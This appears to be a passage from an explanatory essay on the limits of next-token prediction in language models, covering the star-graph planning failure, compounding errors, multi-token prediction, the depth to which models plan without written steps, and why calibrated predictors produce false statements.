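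The last two columns support the explanation. Writing the path backwards removes the hard choice. When the earlier nodes were replaced with placeholder tokens during training, the network could no longer use the shortcut and often learned to plan, but on two of the graphs it learned nothing. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method did not work consistently.

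The shortcut removes help that the network could have gotten from the other nodes in learning the hard one. It doesn't make the hard node any harder in itself, since a network trained to predict only that node also did no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They suspect it affects stories, where a writer has to plan the resolution before the conflict. There is evidence that some models plan a rhyme before writing the line, so any such failure isn't total.

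Objecting to the developer's plan probably doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing search, because the word "mocked" alone makes an objection more likely. A model can therefore reduce its loss without working out the whole argument. Designing a specific test is closer to the star graph. To catch the mix-up between dollars and cents, a tester thinks of the fault first and works back to a price such as 19.99, but in the finished test the price comes before the expected result. A model that reads many such tests could learn to predict the result from the price without learning why the tester chose that price. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the finding that agents' tests are usually correct but miss many faults.

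### Errors that pile up

An older criticism concerns generation, not training. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute one version of it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 200, this is only 0.13.

The star graph shows that this is a separate problem, because the network there goes wrong at the first choice, regardless of the path's length. Given the right first node, a small transformer completed even the longest paths almost without mistakes. The two problems also need different remedies. When a model predicts accurately but sometimes slips, a program can check the output and go back to the last good step. But the program can only keep retrying if the model is guessing, which works when the graph has two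 arms but not when it has a million.

Like Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation for ten-token answers, the formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice, one error can make others more likely. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this problem as "exposure bias": a model that has seen only correct earlier tokens in training may be poorly prepared for its own mistakes. The formula also assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can never repair an error. But most useful replies can be worded in many ways, and a writer can correct a mistake in the next sentence.

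Repair changes the result a great deal. Suppose that while an answer contains an error, each new token has a probability r of putting it right. The probability that the answer is on track after n tokens is then

P(on track) = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)^n

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2 (an invented value), the probability settles at about 0.95 as the answer gets longer.

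Models sometimes correct themselves, as the experiments with planted errors showed. But nobody has a good estimate of r for ordinary work, and some errors can't be undone, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file.

Compounding errors hardly affect the objection to the checkout plan, because the objection is a sentence or two long. They matter more when an agent writes a long set of tests, although the agent can find some of its mistakes by running them.

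### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend training models to predict more than one token ahead. In the usual form of multi-token prediction, the network has k output heads on top of the same layers. At each position, head m predicts the token m places ahead:

L = −(1/T) × Σ_t (1/k) × Σ_m log P_m(x_{t+m} | x₁, …, x_t)

With k = 1, this is the ordinary loss. These output heads are separate from attention heads. A model trained this way can still generate text one token at a time with its first output head. DeepSeek-V3 used a version of the method that makes the extra predictions in sequence.

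Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token prediction on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

The extra token might help only by blocking the shortcut. To check this, the researchers used binary trees, where the path divides at every intermediate node, so the previous node doesn't determine the next. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

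They also tried two less artificial tasks. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. In 3-SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

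The benefit clearly depends on the task, since it was very large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect mathematically for a simplified transformer with two layers and a graph with two short paths. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start, and the model has to name the node between them. The extra output head has to predict the goal, which is always one position back, so training this head teaches the first layer to look one position back. As a result, the final position picks up the goal, and each node in the list of links picks up the node that leads to it. The second layer can then find the goal in the list and read off the node before it, which means the model works backwards from the goal even though it writes the path from the start.

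Under next-token training, the first layer gets its gradient only through the second layer, which initially weights all positions equally. The correct node is somewhere in the list but never one position back, so the gradient pushes the first layer away from the pattern it needs. A network of the same size could represent the solution, but next-token training doesn't reach it.

The proof depends on this layout, although an eight-layer transformer developed similar attention patterns on larger graphs. It is unclear how much the method would help a model design tests, because the models in these experiments predicted at most seven tokens ahead, while the result that explains a test's input may come dozens of tokens later.

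### How far a model can plan without writing

A model can also avoid the difficulty by writing out its steps first. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models can plan without doing this. It also used star graphs, but the model had to name only the first node on the correct arm, so no revealed nodes could help it. The number of steps is the number of nodes from the centre to the goal, not counting the centre.

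| Model | Preparation | Most steps with results above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The success at three steps doesn't conflict with the "complete failure" that Bachmann and Nagarajan found, though Xu and colleagues present it as a correction. The shortest arms in the earlier study had four nodes, and the small transformer failed at four steps too.

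Larger models gained only a few steps, despite having thousands of times as many weights. However, the limit may be less firm than the table suggests. On graphs with five steps, Qwen 3 32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but no better than guessing with two, three or ten, which looks more like luck in training than a fixed limit. The researchers also fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight models on only 2,000 graphs each, and used 100 graphs each for training and testing GPT-4o. They argue that more data probably wouldn't help much, because performance drops so abruptly from nearly perfect to guessing.

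Finding a method seems harder than using it. Models fine-tuned only on five-step graphs could solve some graphs with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when their training included easier graphs. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace, they solved 20-step graphs after only 20 updates.

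It takes only a step or two of inference to notice that the tests never reached the real service and object to the developer's claim. Steps in an argument aren't the same as steps in a graph, but a model seems able to follow a chain this short without writing out its reasoning. Tracing a possible fault through the basket, the currency conversion and the payment service takes more steps, so a model should design better tests if it writes those steps down.

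### Why a good predictor makes false statements

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models would make such errors even if every statement in their training text were true.

Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that separates valid statements from false ones. Half of the test statements come from the distribution of the training text, and half are random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. A model that rarely produced false statements would give them little probability, so the classifier would rarely be wrong. It follows that

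error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and the total probability the true distribution assigns to them.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test statements. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

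A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling the accepted statements' probabilities up or down.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the frequency of such errors using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training text give birthdays that appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about birthdays that the text doesn't contain. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of these questions wrong. For 100 million statements, the theorem's correction terms lower this minimum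 to about 18%, minus δ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result, without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

The estimate applies to facts that follow no pattern. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one.

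The limited value of a mocked test is a general principle, so the estimate gives no reason to expect a model to miss it. But whether a particular payment service expects dollars or cents is an arbitrary fact that may appear on only one page of documentation. A model that guesses wrong could propose a test with the incorrect expected result or contradict a developer who was right.

Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repair. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers a model's average score.

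They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering.

Benchmarks can discourage objections, as can reinforcement learning when every training problem has a solution. If a benchmark accepts only "Tuesday" or "Thursday", a reply that questions the tests scores zero. The effect depends on how closely developers train towards such scores.

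### Would another objective do better?

LeCun has proposed energy-based models, which learn to score how well a whole answer fits a question. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that the chain rule of probability guarantees a next-token predictor can represent any plan, but they object that training may never find the plan. They also doubt that reinforcement learning can fix this later, since it can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes.

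The newer results weaken the case that next-token prediction must be replaced. Written steps and easier examples let models learn the same puzzles with the ordinary loss, and real text contains both. Systems that began with next-token prediction now do well on related tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected all 30 of the impossible mechanics problems. But this success doesn't show that next-token prediction was enough, because such systems have also been through extensive post-training, and some developers already add multi-token prediction during pre-training.

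Changing the number of tokens a model predicts at a time also wouldn't prevent false statements. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time and applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text. A model trained to predict seven tokens ahead would still have to guess a person's birthday if the date wasn't in its training data.
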